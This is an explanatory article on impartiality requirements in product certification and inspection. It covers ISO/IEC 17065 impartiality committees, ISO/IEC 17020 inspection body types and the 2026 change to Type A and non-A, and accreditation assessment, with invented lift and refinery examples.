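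The waiting period applies to the product, not the client, so an engineer who designed a lift maker's door lock could review the same company's safety gear the following week. The certifier would still have to consider whether the engineer was too familiar with the company. The clause does not cover the people who carry out the evaluation. A note refers to separate impartiality requirements for them in clause 6 and in the standards for testing, inspection and auditing.

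The rule for certifying management systems is broader. Standards Malaysia (2010), in accreditation rules that it has since amended, bars people who gave a client management system consultancy from auditing that client or otherwise taking part in its certification. It describes a minimum of two years after the consultancy ends as a recognised safeguard. Clause 4.2.10 of ISO/IEC 17065 does not state when the period begins. The end of the consultancy is the natural choice, but it would help for a certification body to record this, because a designer may keep answering a former client's questions for months after the contract expires.

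### Separating evaluation from the decision

Under clause 7, a reviewer examines all the information and results from the evaluation (7.5.1), and someone decides whether to certify the product (7.6.2). Neither the reviewer nor the decision-maker may have taken part in the evaluation. One person may both review and decide, so each product requires at least two people.

The separation protects against unintended bias as well as corruption. An engineer who has spent three weeks testing a safety gear may have promised the manufacturer a date, or may not want to repeat a test that went badly. A colleague seeing the file for the first time is not under those pressures.

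This only works if the file is complete, because a reviewer without the underlying results could confirm only that someone else had accepted them. ANAB requires the reviewer to have full information on the evaluation and does not accept a review that relies solely on an existing certificate.

The certification body can outsource the evaluation, but it must keep responsibility for and authority over the certification decision (7.6.1). The people who make that decision, other than members of a formal certification committee, must be employed by or under contract with the body or an entity under its organisational control (7.6.3). A certification committee decides on individual products and is different from the impartiality committee, which advises on how the body behaves.

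According to ANAB, the separation applies to each application individually. An engineer may evaluate one safety gear and review a colleague's evaluation of another on the same day. This lets very small bodies comply, but it also lets two engineers review each other's work all year, each knowing that a harsh review may bring one in return. Clause 7 does not forbid this, so the body would have to recognise it as a risk and perhaps bring in an outside reviewer occasionally.

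### What the impartiality committee advises on

Even with the bans and the separation of roles, clients still pay the certifier. To address this and other remaining ties, clause 5.2 requires every certification body to have a "mechanism for safeguarding impartiality". According to a note, this can be a committee, and most of the practical guidance is written for committees. The foreword to ISO/IEC 17065 lists improvements to the mechanism among the major changes from its 1996 predecessor, ISO/IEC Guide 65.

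The committee advises on the body's impartiality policies, on any tendency to let commercial considerations interfere with impartial work, and on other matters that affect confidence in certification, including openness (5.2.1). A2LA, an American accreditation body, gives two examples in guidance from March 2026. In the first, a certifier charges an "expedite fee" for a faster decision, and the committee could conclude that the process does not safeguard impartiality. In the second, a laboratory used by the certifier turns out to have issued fraudulent test reports, and the committee considers whether this damages trust in the certificates.

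In both examples the committee looks at a practice or an event that could affect many certificates. It does not have to check individual products, and it would rarely have the time. A certification body may give the committee other tasks, including a part in certification decisions, as long as those tasks do not compromise its main role.

Clause 5.1.4 requires a certification body to keep the power to appoint and remove the members of any committee involved in the certification process. If the impartiality committee took part in certification decisions, the managers it is supposed to watch would have to be able to dismiss its members.

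Several certifiers can share an impartiality committee, or the owner of a certification scheme can run one. A shared committee probably depends less on the goodwill of any one certifier's management, although its members would have to keep each certifier's confidential information from its competitors.

The new edition is unlikely to change much of this. iTeh Standards' overview of the draft amendment, *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012/prA1* (2025), lists no change to the mechanism.

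### Who sits on the committee

A certification body must identify the parties with a significant interest in its work and invite them to join the impartiality committee (5.2.4). These parties can include its clients, its clients' customers, trade associations, regulators and consumer organisations. One representative for each interest can be enough. The body must formally document how the committee is set up, to ensure that representation is balanced and no single interest predominates (5.2.2).

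The certification body's own personnel, whether employees or outside contractors, count as a single interest. Without this rule, the body could send its technical director, its sales manager and a freelance auditor to the committee and claim that they represented three interests.

A certifier can also balance the committee by weighting its members' input. In A2LA's example, the members are the scheme owner and two of the certifier's staff, and each staff member's input counts half as much as the scheme owner's, so the two sides have equal weight. The certifier can't outvote the scheme owner, but if the committee votes by majority, the certifier can still block every recommendation. The arrangement would fail if the certifier owned the scheme, as many do, because the committee would represent only one interest.

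A larger committee works better. With three staff members and three outside representatives, the certifier has half of the votes if each member has one vote, or a quarter if the staff share one.

The European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, has received several questions about committee membership. EA's *FAQ* presents its answers as the consensus view of the EA Certification Committee, intended for information and to harmonise practice among accreditation bodies. The answers are not additional requirements, but an assessor is likely to challenge a certifier that ignores them.

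European Accreditation's *Question 43.9 ISO/IEC 17065 Cl. 5.2.1 Person Mechanism for Impartiality* (2022) calls it "quite unlikely" that a single person could be the whole impartiality mechanism, though its reasoning is firmer than that phrase suggests. Even a person with authority to speak for several important parties is not allowed to do so, so there is no obvious way for one person to provide a balance of interests.

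According to European Accreditation's *Question 44.6 ISO/IEC 17065* (2022), the certifier's staff may sit on the impartiality committee and vote, as long as they count as one interest and do not predominate. Additional staff, including top managers, may attend as observers. Managers who attend can answer questions on the spot, but a client's representative may hesitate to criticise the certifier in front of the director who oversees the client's certificates.

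Committee members need no particular qualifications. In 2013 the International Accreditation Forum still expected accreditation bodies to check that a management system certifier had set competence criteria for its committee. European Accreditation's *Competence criteria and evaluation for members of committee for safeguarding impartiality* (2025) concludes that such criteria are no longer necessary unless members take part in certification, and takes the same approach to ISO/IEC 17065. A consumer representative can therefore join without knowing how a safety gear works. This makes recruitment easier and prevents the certifier from excluding critics for lack of expertise, but a member who does not understand the work may miss a conflict that an engineer would notice.

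The rule on predominance is harder to apply to clients. A committee might have two lift makers, their trade association, a component supplier and one tenants' group. The four industry members may disagree about much else, but all benefit from quick, inexpensive certificates. ISO/IEC 17065 expressly counts the certifier's personnel as one interest, but it does not expressly do so for clients and their associations. An assessor could still argue that industry predominates, but only from the general wording.

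The tenants' group may also decline the certifier's invitation. A2LA accepts that a balanced committee is sometimes impossible, but expects the certifier to keep seeking members. A certifier that stops trying risks a nonconformity.

### Access to information and the right to act alone

The committee is entitled to all the information it needs for its functions (5.2.2), including the body's account of how it treats its risks. ANAB explains that members have access to information "supplied by the certification body". This reliance on the body is the weak point, because members can ask for a document only if they know or suspect that it exists.

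The committee's advice does not bind management. If top management does not follow it, the committee has the right to take independent action, for example by informing the authorities, the accreditation body or other stakeholders (5.2.3). The committee cannot veto a certificate, dismiss a manager or impose a fine, so its power depends on informing those who can act. An accreditation body can withdraw the accreditation that the certifier needs for its business.

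Members must respect confidentiality when they do this. Clause 4.5 protects almost everything the certifier learns about a client, unless the information is public or the client has agreed to its release. Clause 5.2.3 also mentions confidentiality towards the certification body, which is in tension with a right to report that body. The sensible reading is that members may describe the certifier's conduct but should leave out client names and product details. However, a nervous member could easily read the clause more broadly and decide not to report.

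Under clause 5.2.3, management also "should" document its reasons for rejecting advice, and "should not" follow advice that conflicts with its operating procedures or with mandatory requirements. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. A2LA concludes that a certifier may validly depart from this part of the clause. Management can therefore reject the committee's advice without recording why and still conform to the standard. The exception for operating procedures is odd, since management writes those procedures and the committee's job includes questioning them.

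### An invented dispute over a waiting period

A lift certifier with 14 employees has set its waiting period at 12 months. One of its reviewers joined 14 months ago from a design consultancy, where she helped a lift maker design a new safety gear. The gear has now been submitted for certification. The certifier has only two people qualified to review safety gear, and the other one evaluated this gear, so he cannot review it under clause 7.5.1.

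The reviewer disclosed her earlier work when she signed her declaration. The certifier recorded the work in its risk analysis and noted that the waiting period had ended. It has formally complied with clause 4.2.10 and plans to let her review the file.

The certifier's impartiality committee has six members. They come from a lift makers' association, a federation of building owners, a disability organisation, the authority that monitors product safety, and the certifier itself, whose technical director and quality manager share one vote. The managing director attends as an observer.

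The meeting papers contain one line on the subject, "Reviewer's former employment: waiting period complete." The building owners' representative asks what the reviewer did in her former job. Nobody in the room knows, so the committee uses its right of access and asks for the declaration. She had calculated the forces in the part that grips the guide rail, according to the declaration, so she would be reviewing tests of her own calculations.

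The association's representative objects to any delay, because the lift maker is one of his members and has customers waiting. Clause 5.2 does not require him to leave the room. Clause 4.2.12 requires committees that could influence certification to act impartially, but this committee's members have interests, and he is there to put the manufacturers' case. The arrangement relies on the other members to answer him. The woman from the disability organisation points out that wheelchair users cannot take the stairs if an owner has to shut down a lift with faulty gear.

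The product safety authority's representative asks how long a new safety gear takes to reach the certifier. The technical director estimates 18 months from the first drawings, so a 12-month waiting period will often expire before the product arrives. It would have stopped the reviewer from handling gear that was nearly finished when she left, but not gear that was still in early design.

The committee proposes that an outside reviewer handle this application and that, in future, nobody review a product they helped to design, however long ago. Three of the outside members vote in favour and the association's representative votes against. The quality manager supports the proposal and the technical director opposes it, each adding half a vote, so the result is 3.5 to 1.5 in favour.

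The managing director rejects both changes. An outside reviewer would cost money and take six weeks to find, and the certifier has followed its own rule. He gives no written reasons, which the standard recommends but does not require.

The committee's chair then writes to the accreditation body, describing the waiting period, the 18-month development time and the kind of work the reviewer had done, without naming the reviewer, the lift maker or the model. The accreditation body asks the certifier to show why 12 months is long enough to protect the review. The certifier cannot, because it took the figure from another company's manual. It hires an outside reviewer, who asks for one more test before recommending certification, and it adopts the committee's rule for future products. The lift maker gets its certificate nine weeks late.

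The committee succeeded here because the reviewer was honest and one member asked about a routine line in the papers. If the reviewer had left the safety gear out of her declaration, the committee would have had nothing to find. Even with that declaration, she would have conducted the review if the chair had been less determined and the managing director had ignored the chair.

### Why management system certifiers no longer need a committee

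The 2011 edition of the standard for management system certifiers, then numbered ISO/IEC 17021, required a committee for safeguarding impartiality. The 2015 edition, ISO/IEC 17021-1, instead requires certifiers to identify appropriate interested parties and consult them in a balanced way on matters that affect impartiality. According to European Accreditation's 2025 answer, a note describes a committee as one way of doing this.

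European Accreditation records the change without explaining it. Most plausibly, the drafters wanted to require a result and leave the method open, as they do for risk analysis. A committee can hold every scheduled meeting without influencing anything, and a certifier may learn a great deal by telephoning the right people instead. European Accreditation's reading supports this explanation, because it treats demonstrably effective consultation as the only thing an assessor can enforce. The drafters may also have considered the cost to small bodies.

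| | ISO/IEC 17065:2012 | ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Have a mechanism for safeguarding impartiality | Identify interested parties and consult them |
| Committee | The usual form | One option |
| Balance | No single interest may predominate | The same |
| Competence criteria for members | None, unless they take part in certification | The same |

A body that certifies both products and management systems gains little from the change because it still needs a mechanism under ISO/IEC 17065. A note lets it use one committee for both purposes if the committee meets all the requirements of clause 5.2.

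Critics of committees can point to most of the weaknesses above. The certifier chooses whom to invite and prepares the papers, and some of the members are its own clients. Outsiders give up their time to discuss a business they may barely understand. The committee could also make matters worse if managers cite its minutes as proof of impartiality and stop looking for problems themselves. Separate consultations could reach a disability organisation that would answer a short letter but never send someone to a half-day meeting.

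Separate consultations, though, give the certifier even more control, because it writes the questions and summarises the answers, and the people consulted do not hear one another. In the invented dispute, a letter might have asked whether a 12-month waiting period seemed reasonable, and most recipients would probably have agreed that it did. The problem emerged only because one member asked about the reviewer's old job, another asked about the development time, and the technical director was there to reply.

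ISO/IEC 17065 gives the committee the right to see the necessary information and the right to bypass management, for example by writing to an accreditation body. These rights matter more than the meeting itself. The duty to consult that European Accreditation quotes from ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes neither. A drafter who wanted more flexibility could have dropped the committee and still given both rights to those consulted. The case for keeping them is strong in product certification, where a wrong decision can put a faulty safety gear into hundreds of lifts. Even if few committees ever write to an accreditation body, a managing director who knows that the chair can do so has a reason to take the committee's advice seriously.

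## Inspection body types A, B and C, and the 2026 change to A and non-A

ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies into types by their ties to the things they inspect, rather than requiring an impartiality committee. The accreditation body confirms the type. A building owner can tell from the type whether a lift inspector's employer might also maintain lifts.

### Types A, B and C in the 2012 edition

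The 2012 edition tied its types to the first, second and third parties of ISO/IEC 17000. A body that offered third-party inspection had to meet the Type A requirements, and PJLA's *LF-56-Inspection* (2016), a checklist from a US accreditation body, applies those requirements to third-party bodies only. A Type A body could inspect for anyone, but neither the body, its staff nor the rest of its legal entity could be involved in the design, manufacture, supply, installation, purchase, ownership, use or maintenance of the items inspected.

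A Type B body was an in-house unit, such as a factory's inspection department. It had to be a separate part of its parent organisation and could inspect only for that parent. The organisation chart and reporting lines had to separate the inspectors' responsibilities from those of other staff. The unit and its inspectors could not design, manufacture, supply, install, use or maintain the items they inspected, but the rest of the company could. The list of banned activities for Type B leaves out purchase and ownership, probably because the parent often owns what the unit inspects.

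Type C was the loosest category. The body had to be an identifiable part of its organisation but not necessarily a separate one, and it could inspect for its parent, for outsiders or for both. Its staff could design or maintain the kind of item they inspected, but the organisation had to segregate inspection adequately from its other work. Nobody could inspect an item they had designed, made, supplied, installed or maintained unless a regulatory requirement explicitly allowed it.

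| 2012 edition | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Independent of the parties involved | Separate in-house unit | Identifiable part of an organisation that deals with the items |
| May inspect for | Anyone | Its parent only | Its parent, outsiders or both |
| Barred for the body and its staff | Design, manufacture, supply, installation, purchase, ownership, use, maintenance | The same, except purchase and ownership | No general ban, but nobody may inspect an item they have worked on |
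| Barred for the rest of the legal entity | The same as for the body | Nothing | Nothing |

The phrase "items inspected" could mean the particular lifts that a body examines or lifts in general. ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020) interpreted it generally, as the kinds of item named in the body's scope of accreditation, such as pressure vessels. A Type A lift inspector therefore could not maintain any lift, even one it never inspected. ILAC wanted to keep market pressures away from inspectors, since an inspector who also services lifts competes with other service firms and might have to inspect a competitor's work. ILAC also counted consultancy on the items as a conflicting activity.

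This reading is hard to satisfy in sectors where almost everyone with the right knowledge also works in the trade. ILAC mentioned food and farming as a market with very many producers, but did not relax the reading for such markets. It suggested Type C for sectors where most potential inspectors are engaged with the items they would inspect.

ILAC also ruled out partial compliance with the bans on the body, its staff and its legal entity. A laboratory can analyse the risk from a relationship that threatens its impartiality and adopt controls, but a Type A body that maintained even one lift could not manage the conflict through a procedure and had to give up either the maintenance or its Type A status. ILAC was more flexible about links to separate companies, which a body could address through control measures.

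### Type A in the 2026 edition

Annex A of the 2026 edition keeps this structure. According to the text that NATA reproduces, a Type A body must first be independent of the parties involved. NATA takes these parties to include purchasers and regulators, but not the general public. This fits ISO/IEC 17000, which treats a regulator as a second party. A state inspectorate that belongs to the regulator it reports to may therefore find it hard to qualify as Type A, even though neither sells anything.

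The body and its personnel may not do anything that can conflict with their independence of judgement. In particular, they may not take part in the design, manufacture, supply, installation, purchase, ownership, use or maintenance of the item inspected "or similar competitive items". The same list applies to the whole legal entity the body belongs to.

The words about competitive items are new. They put much of ILAC's broad reading into the standard and may go slightly further. For example, if a body's scope covers only hydraulic lifts and its parent company maintains electric ones, ILAC's reading might not have covered the parent, because electric lifts are outside the scope. The new wording may cover it, because electric lifts compete with hydraulic lifts for the same buildings. The new wording also closes a gap that remains in ISO/IEC 17065, where the ban on manufacturing refers only to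 "the certified product".

NATA's guidance does not specify how similar or how competitive an item has to be, so some borderline cases are unclear. For example, an escalator can replace a lift in a shopping centre but not in a 20-storey block of flats.

A note in the 2012 edition allowed a Type A body to buy, own and use items of the kind it inspects if it needed them for its own operations, and allowed its staff to do so for personal purposes. Without this exception, a literal reading of the ban on purchase and use would stop a lift inspection body from using the lift in its own offices and a car inspector from driving to work. The note did not extend to maintaining or supplying items, and it would not have covered a body that bought lifts to rent them out. NATA describes the Type A requirement as clarified but otherwise unchanged, so the same reading should hold under the new edition.

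### Links to other companies

A Type A body may also not have certain links to a separate legal entity that carries out any of the barred activities. Annex A lists four kinds of link. Here they are with the lift inspector as an example:

| Link to a company that makes, owns or maintains lifts | When the link is acceptable | Example of an acceptable link |
|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | The owners cannot influence the outcome of an inspection | A pension fund holds a few shares in both companies |
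| The owners' appointees on both boards | Their functions have no influence on the outcome | A director deals only with the pension scheme |
| Direct reporting to the same higher management | This cannot influence the outcome, and the reporting does not concern the barred activities | Both companies send their accounts to one finance director |
| Any other means of influencing the outcome, including contracts that give control or authority | Never, since the ability to influence the outcome is what makes it a link | None |

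Every row concerns whether someone is able to influence an inspection, so an owner's promise never to interfere is not enough. The body has to remove the owner's power to interfere, for example by changing its articles of association so that shareholders have no say in inspections.

NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020 Standard Application Document* (2026) gives five examples of such an ability. Four are influence over which inspector goes to a particular job or customer, whether an item is judged to conform, an individual inspector's pay, and the remuneration for particular jobs or customers. The fifth is the power to start alternative work practices for a particular job, such as a shorter inspection for a favoured client.

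All five of NATA's examples concern individual inspectors, jobs or customers. They don't clearly cover general power over the business. An owner who halves the inspection budget leaves every inspector less time for each lift, without choosing an inspector or a verdict. An assessor could still object, since the list only gives examples, but it would be hard to limit that objection because every owner has some influence on the budget.

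Whether an inspection body can be Type A also depends heavily on its legal form. A lift maker's inspection department cannot be Type A, because it belongs to a legal entity that makes lifts. If the lift maker moves the same people into a subsidiary, the rule on separate entities applies instead, and that rule has exceptions, so the subsidiary might qualify. It would still have to show that its parent cannot influence the outcome of an inspection, which is difficult when the parent appoints its directors.

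### Type non-A in the 2026 edition

Every inspection body that does not meet the Type A requirements must meet a shorter set, which has two parts.

The first part requires the legal entity to provide safeguards that adequately segregate inspection from its other activities, in both responsibility and accountability. This places the duty on the whole company, which makes sense because a head of inspection cannot reorganise the production department. Annex A does not define "adequate", but obvious safeguards would be a separate manager for inspection and a rule that only this manager can change an inspector's findings. Clause 5.2.2 also requires the inspection body to be identifiable within its legal entity. A note in ISO/IEC's final draft describes this as being visible in the general organisation and structure. If the inspection body inspects for its own legal entity, clause 5.2.5 now requires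 internal agreements in place of the contracts an outside client would sign.

The second part, the same-person rule, is that one person may not inspect an item and also design, manufacture, supply, install, service or maintain it. The rule applies to each item separately, so a technician may service one lift and inspect the one next to it.

As an exception, one person may do both where "a scheme requirement explicitly allows" it and this does not compromise the inspection results. The 2012 edition allowed this only under a regulatory requirement, for which ILAC accepted either legislation or publicly available guidance from a regulator. An inspection scheme is any set of rules and procedures that describes the item, the requirements and the method of inspection, and an industry sector can run one. On the wording alone, a trade association of lift maintenance firms could therefore write the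 exception for its own members. The accreditation body could still object that the arrangement compromises the results, but it would have to make that argument in each case.

NATA reads the exception even more generously. It takes "explicitly" to mean "clearly" and notes that Australian regulations often do not identify independence requirements for inspection. If the person who inspects an item may then be asked to repair it or make it safe, NATA requires the inspection body to tell the client and obtain the client's acceptance. It suggests that the body consider safeguards against later claims of bias or over-servicing, such as taking photographs, having the client accept the findings and keeping the replaced parts.

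These precautions are sensible against unnecessary repairs. If a technician reports a worn brake and replaces it the same afternoon, anyone can examine the old brake. The precautions are much weaker when a technician passes their own poor repair, because there is no replaced part to keep. The client's consent is also a doubtful substitute for a rule in a scheme, because the building owner can consent but the tenants who use the lift have no part in the agreement.

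### What disappeared with Type B

NATA says the new non-A requirements come from the old requirements for Type C. Annex A no longer includes the additional restrictions on Type B, so a former Type B body can stop following several of them and keep its accreditation.

The most visible loss is the rule that a Type B unit could inspect only for its parent organization, whereas a non-A body may inspect for anyone. The loss matters less than it might seem, because an outside client can decide for itself whether to trust a competitor's inspectors.

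Removing the ban on other work is more serious. Type B inspectors could not maintain any items of the kind they inspected, but non-A inspectors may spend most of the week on maintenance, as long as they never inspect an item they have worked on themselves. They may then be reluctant to report a close colleague's mistake, or may expect the colleague to overlook theirs.

The 2026 change also removes the explicit ban on Type B inspectors using the items they inspect. The same-person rule for non-A bodies covers design, manufacture, supply, installation, servicing and maintenance, but not use. Read on its own, the rule would allow a furnace operator to inspect the furnace they run, even though they may want to keep it running to meet a production target. The duty to segregate inspection from other activities should prevent this, but unlike the old ban, it depends on an assessor's view of what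 is adequate.

Finally, the "non-A" label is less informative than the old ones. A non-A body might be a strictly separate unit with no other duties, or a few technicians who take turns doing inspections alongside their other work. Its bias could also run in either direction. A factory's own inspectors may be tempted to overlook a defect that would stop production, while a maintenance firm can earn money by repairing the defects it finds. The old types did not show the direction of bias directly, but a regulator could at least tell from "Type B" that the inspectors did not sell repairs.

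A company may keep all of the old restrictions voluntarily, and many probably will, because reorganising an inspection department takes effort. A regulator or insurer that relied on Type B can also write the restrictions into its own scheme. It has to notice the change first, because a rule that requires only "Type B" will refer to a category the current edition no longer includes.

### Why CASCO merged the types

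ISO's one-sentence explanation for the change is that two types reduce ambiguity and improve practical application. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* repeats this almost word for word. Neither describes the ambiguity, but the 2012 text contains some possible sources of it.

The difference between a "separate" and an "identifiable" part of an organisation can be unclear. In a factory with four inspectors, an assessor could argue for either. It can also be unclear what counts as the parent organisation, which is the only one a Type B unit may inspect for. If a refinery owns half of a neighbouring storage terminal, its Type B unit may or may not be allowed to inspect the terminal's tanks.

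The 2012 types may also have left out some bodies. Types B and C were for parts of organisations that dealt with the items being inspected. For example, a separate inspection company might have an owner who also owns a lift maker and decides which inspector goes where. The company fails Type A because of the owner's influence, but it is not part of the lift maker. An assessor could fit it into Type B or C by stretching the word "organisation" to cover everything the owner controls. The 2026 edition makes this unnecessary, because non-A includes every body that fails the Type A requirements.

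A regulator could reasonably have asked CASCO to repair Type B instead. A clearer definition of "parent organisation" would have resolved the storage terminal case, and a residual category could have covered the inspection company with the difficult owner. CASCO's choice makes the system simpler for accreditation bodies and inspection bodies but gives less information to the people who rely on the reports. The choice is easier to defend if few of those people understood the difference between B and C, which seems likely, although neither ISO nor European Accreditation offers evidence for this.

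Some disagreement remains under the new types. European Accreditation (2026) plans to collect practical cases that need interpretation so that its members can develop a common approach.

### Different types for different activities

According to a note to clause 5.1 of the new edition, one inspection body can meet different independence requirements for different activities, so its type can vary by activity. A company that maintains lifts could be non-A for inspecting lifts and Type A for inspecting playground equipment, provided that inspection is its only involvement with playground equipment and it has no forbidden links to companies involved in other ways.

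Under the 2012 edition, ILAC did not allow a body to offer two types for the same activity. Without this rule, a maintenance firm could have called itself Type A for the lifts it did not service and Type C for those it did. The words "similar competitive items" should have the same effect in the new edition, since the lifts the firm services are similar to the others.

NATA must confirm the body's type during the assessment and may examine the structure of the entire legal entity to do so. The type can change later if the body's arrangements change, but the body must formally notify NATA and show that it meets the requirements for the new type. Selling a maintenance division might allow a non-A body to become Type A, and buying one would have the reverse effect.

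Clause 5.1 also requires a body to meet any independence requirements in the inspection scheme. A scheme owner or legislator may require Type A. A non-A body is then ineligible for that work, however well it segregates its staff, but it can still be accredited and work for clients who are free to choose either type.

### A decision procedure for the 2026 edition

The procedure below applies to one inspection activity at a time. "Such items" means the items that the body inspects and similar competitive items. The first two questions do not cover the ordinary use that the 2012 note allowed.

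| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the body or any of its staff design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain such items? | Go to 6 | Go to 2 |
| 2. Does any other part of the same legal entity do so? | Go to 6 | Go to 3 |
| 3. Is there a link of ownership, board membership, management or any other kind to a separate company that does so? | Go to 4 | Go to 5 |
| 4. Could the link influence the outcome of an inspection? | Go to 6 | Go to 5 |
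| 5. Is the body otherwise independent of the parties involved, with no other activity that could conflict with its judgement? | Type A | Go to 6 |
| 6. Does the legal entity adequately segregate inspection from its other activities? | Go to 7 | Neither type |
| 7. Does anyone inspect an item that they have designed, made, supplied, installed, serviced or maintained? | Go to 8 | Type non-A |
| 8. Does the scheme explicitly allow this, and are the results still sound? | Type non-A | Neither type |

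If the result is "neither type", the body has to change something before it can meet the standard for that activity. If the result is "Type non-A", the body should check whether the scheme or the law requires Type A before it accepts the work.

The first two questions usually have clear answers. Questions 4 and 6 require the most judgement, because people can disagree about what could influence an inspection and how much segregation is adequate.

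The early questions for the 2012 edition are similar but refer only to the items inspected. An in-house body that fails them is Type B if it is separate from the rest of its organisation, inspects only for its parent, and keeps its staff out of design, manufacture, supply, installation, use and maintenance. Otherwise it must meet the Type C requirements.

### An independent lift inspector

A hypothetical company employs 20 inspectors and examines lifts for building owners. It does not sell or repair anything. An investment fund owns 40% of the company and 25% of a lift maker. A fund manager sits on both boards and approves each inspector's annual bonus.

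The company passes the first two questions. But the fund links it to a lift maker, and the fund manager can influence the pay of individual inspectors, which is one of NATA's five examples. She could reward inspectors who are lenient with the lift maker's products, and it does not matter whether she ever has. As things stand, the company is not Type A under the 2026 edition. It would have had the same problem under the 2012 edition, which had similar rules on links.

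The company has its managing director decide bonuses and changes the board's rules so that no director can intervene in assignments, findings, pay or working methods. This probably makes it Type A under both editions, although a shareholder with 40% of the votes may help choose the managing director. An assessor would have to decide whether such indirect influence could affect an inspection.

The assessor then learns that one inspector repairs lifts at weekends for a firm 200 kilometres away. The company has never inspected a lift there and considers the risk negligible. Under ILAC's reading of the 2012 edition, the lifts he maintains count as "items inspected", and under the 2026 edition they count as similar competitive items. No control measure can solve this, so he has to stop or the company loses its Type A status for lifts.

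### A refinery's own inspection unit

A refinery has a unit of nine inspectors who examine its pressure vessels and pipes. The unit reports to the head of safety, and its inspectors do no other work. The unit cannot be Type A under either edition, because it belongs to a legal entity that owns and uses the vessels.

A refinery's in-house unit that inspects only the refinery's own vessels is Type B under the 2012 edition. If it agreed to inspect a neighbouring chemical plant's vessels too, it would lose Type B. It would become Type C even for the refinery's vessels, because a body could not offer two types for one activity. Under the 2026 edition, the unit is non-A whether or not it takes the new client.

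During the annual shutdown, the refinery is short of fitters and asks two inspectors to help repair vessels. The type B rules would have forbidden this outright. As a non-A body, the unit may agree if colleagues inspect the repaired vessels and the refinery keeps inspection and repair adequately separate. An assessor might accept two inspectors helping for one week, but would have more reason to object if half of the unit spent every spring in the maintenance department.

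The refinery could also turn the unit into a subsidiary. The unit would then be outside the legal entity that owns the vessels, but the refinery would still be its owner and main customer. The subsidiary would still be non-A unless the refinery gave up all influence over inspections.

### A lift maintenance firm that also inspects

A lift maintenance firm has 30 technicians, six of whom also carry out periodic inspections for building owners. The firm was Type C under the 2012 edition and is non-A under the 2026 edition. It has to separate maintenance from inspection and make sure nobody inspects a lift they have serviced.

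The firm could satisfy the same-person rule by pairing technicians so that each inspects the lifts the other maintains. This carries the same risk of mutual leniency as when two engineers at a certifier review each other's work, and the firm must reduce that risk. Rotating inspectors unpredictably would help, as would assigning inspections to technicians who have no maintenance contracts.

The firm also serves an island with 11 lifts and one resident technician. Sending a second person for each inspection is expensive. Under the 2012 edition, the technician could inspect lifts he had serviced only if a law or a regulator's published guidance explicitly allowed it. Under the 2026 edition, permission in an inspection scheme may be enough, and under NATA's reading, the building owners' informed acceptance might be enough where the regulations don't address the question. Neither edition allows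 the exception if it compromises the results.

If the law reserves periodic inspection for Type A bodies, none of this helps, because the firm cannot carry out periodic inspections of any of its customers' lifts, on the island or elsewhere.

| Invented body | 2012 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lift inspector while the fund manager approves bonuses | Fails Type A | Fails Type A |
| Lift inspector after the changes, without the weekend repairs | Type A | Type A |
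| Refinery unit that inspects only for the refinery | Type B | Type non-A |
| Refinery unit that also inspects for its neighbour | Type C | Type non-A |
| Lift maintenance firm | Type C | Type non-A |

### What the type does not measure

An inspection body's type does not show how much it depends on one client's fees. If the independent lift inspector earns 70% of its income from a single property company, and a competitor earns no more than 2% from any client, both can still be Type A.

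Fee dependence fits better under the general duty to treat threats to impartiality, as with the materials laboratory and its largest client, than under the last of the four links in Annex A. That link covers "any means" that can give a separate company the ability to influence an inspection. The wording could cover the property company, which owns and uses lifts and can exert influence by threatening to take its business elsewhere. But every paying client can make that threat to some degree, and Annex A sets no percentage at which it becomes too strong. Its example is a contract that establishes control or authority, which an ordinary customer does not have.

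That duty applies to every inspection body. ISO's introduction to the new edition says that the types reflect the level of independence and that the impartiality requirements apply equally to both types. ILAC similarly said of the 2012 edition that Type A status removed only certain risks, and that the body still had to find and treat the others. For example, a Type A inspector may have a boss who expects eight inspections a day.

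ILAC notes that the competence requirements for Types A and C were the same, so a body's type does not indicate how competent it is. A refinery's own inspectors may know its vessels better than any outside inspector. They may also face less commercial pressure in one respect, since the refinery cannot easily replace them with a cheaper provider, though their managers can put pressure on them in other ways.

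Unlike ISO/IEC 17065, the impartiality clauses of ISO/IEC 17020:2026 do not require an inspection body to tell outsiders how it is financed. A building owner who wants to know how much a lift inspector depends on its largest client therefore has to ask, and the inspector may decline to answer.

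## How accreditation assessors check impartiality

An accreditation assessor can ask a lift inspection body about its largest client and expect an answer, because a body that hides its client list is unlikely to stay accredited. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, governs the assessment. Accredia (2017) lists three assessment activities: examining documents, visiting the body's offices and accompanying its staff on jobs.

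A certificate doesn't show whether a pass was biased, so assessors look mainly at the conditions under which people reach their results, such as who sets an inspector's pay and what happened the last time a client complained.

### Documents and company records

Assessors usually start with the document review. The form in *Cross Reference Matrix cum Document Review Report* (2026), from the Indian accreditation body NABCB, records the inspection body's independence type, key staff and documents. The assessment team adds its findings, and the lead assessor signs them. Assessors use the same form for initial assessments, surveillance and reassessments.

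A document review is good at finding gaps, such as a missing risk analysis, but shows little about how a body behaves. In P15, its guidance on the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, ILAC recommends a written commitment to impartiality but warns that policies and procedures may not signal that integrity is present. An inspection body can, for example, buy its impartiality policy from a consultant who sells the same one to other bodies.

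Ownership is easier to verify because some of the evidence comes from outside the body. Italian assessors use Chamber of Commerce records. For the lift inspector whose investment fund also owns part of a lift maker, these records would show the fund's 40% stake and its manager's seat on the board, but not that she approves each inspector's bonus. The assessor would have to learn that from board minutes, bonus letters or an inspector.

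Assessors can use organisation charts to check formal authority, such as whether the head of an in-house laboratory reports to the production manager. ILAC also suggests giving information on people who work for both the inspection body and other departments, since their influence may not be obvious from a chart. A production manager with no formal authority over the laboratory may still decide whether it gets a new testing machine.

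Contracts can show a payment that depends on a pass, or a client's right to cancel all its work at a week's notice. Accredia has its assessors read contracts with sales agents, outside samplers, landlords and part-time staff. Reading contracts will not uncover an unwritten promise of more work.

The assessor can compare the written pay scheme for inspectors with a few payslips, because the company may not follow the scheme. A bonus "at the manager's discretion" is harder to check because the payslip shows the amount but not the reason. The assessor could ask the manager why two inspectors with similar workloads received different bonuses.

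Staff declare only the ties they remember and are willing to admit. An assessor can check their declarations against CVs and company records, which may show a former employer or a directorship but are unlikely to show a friendship.

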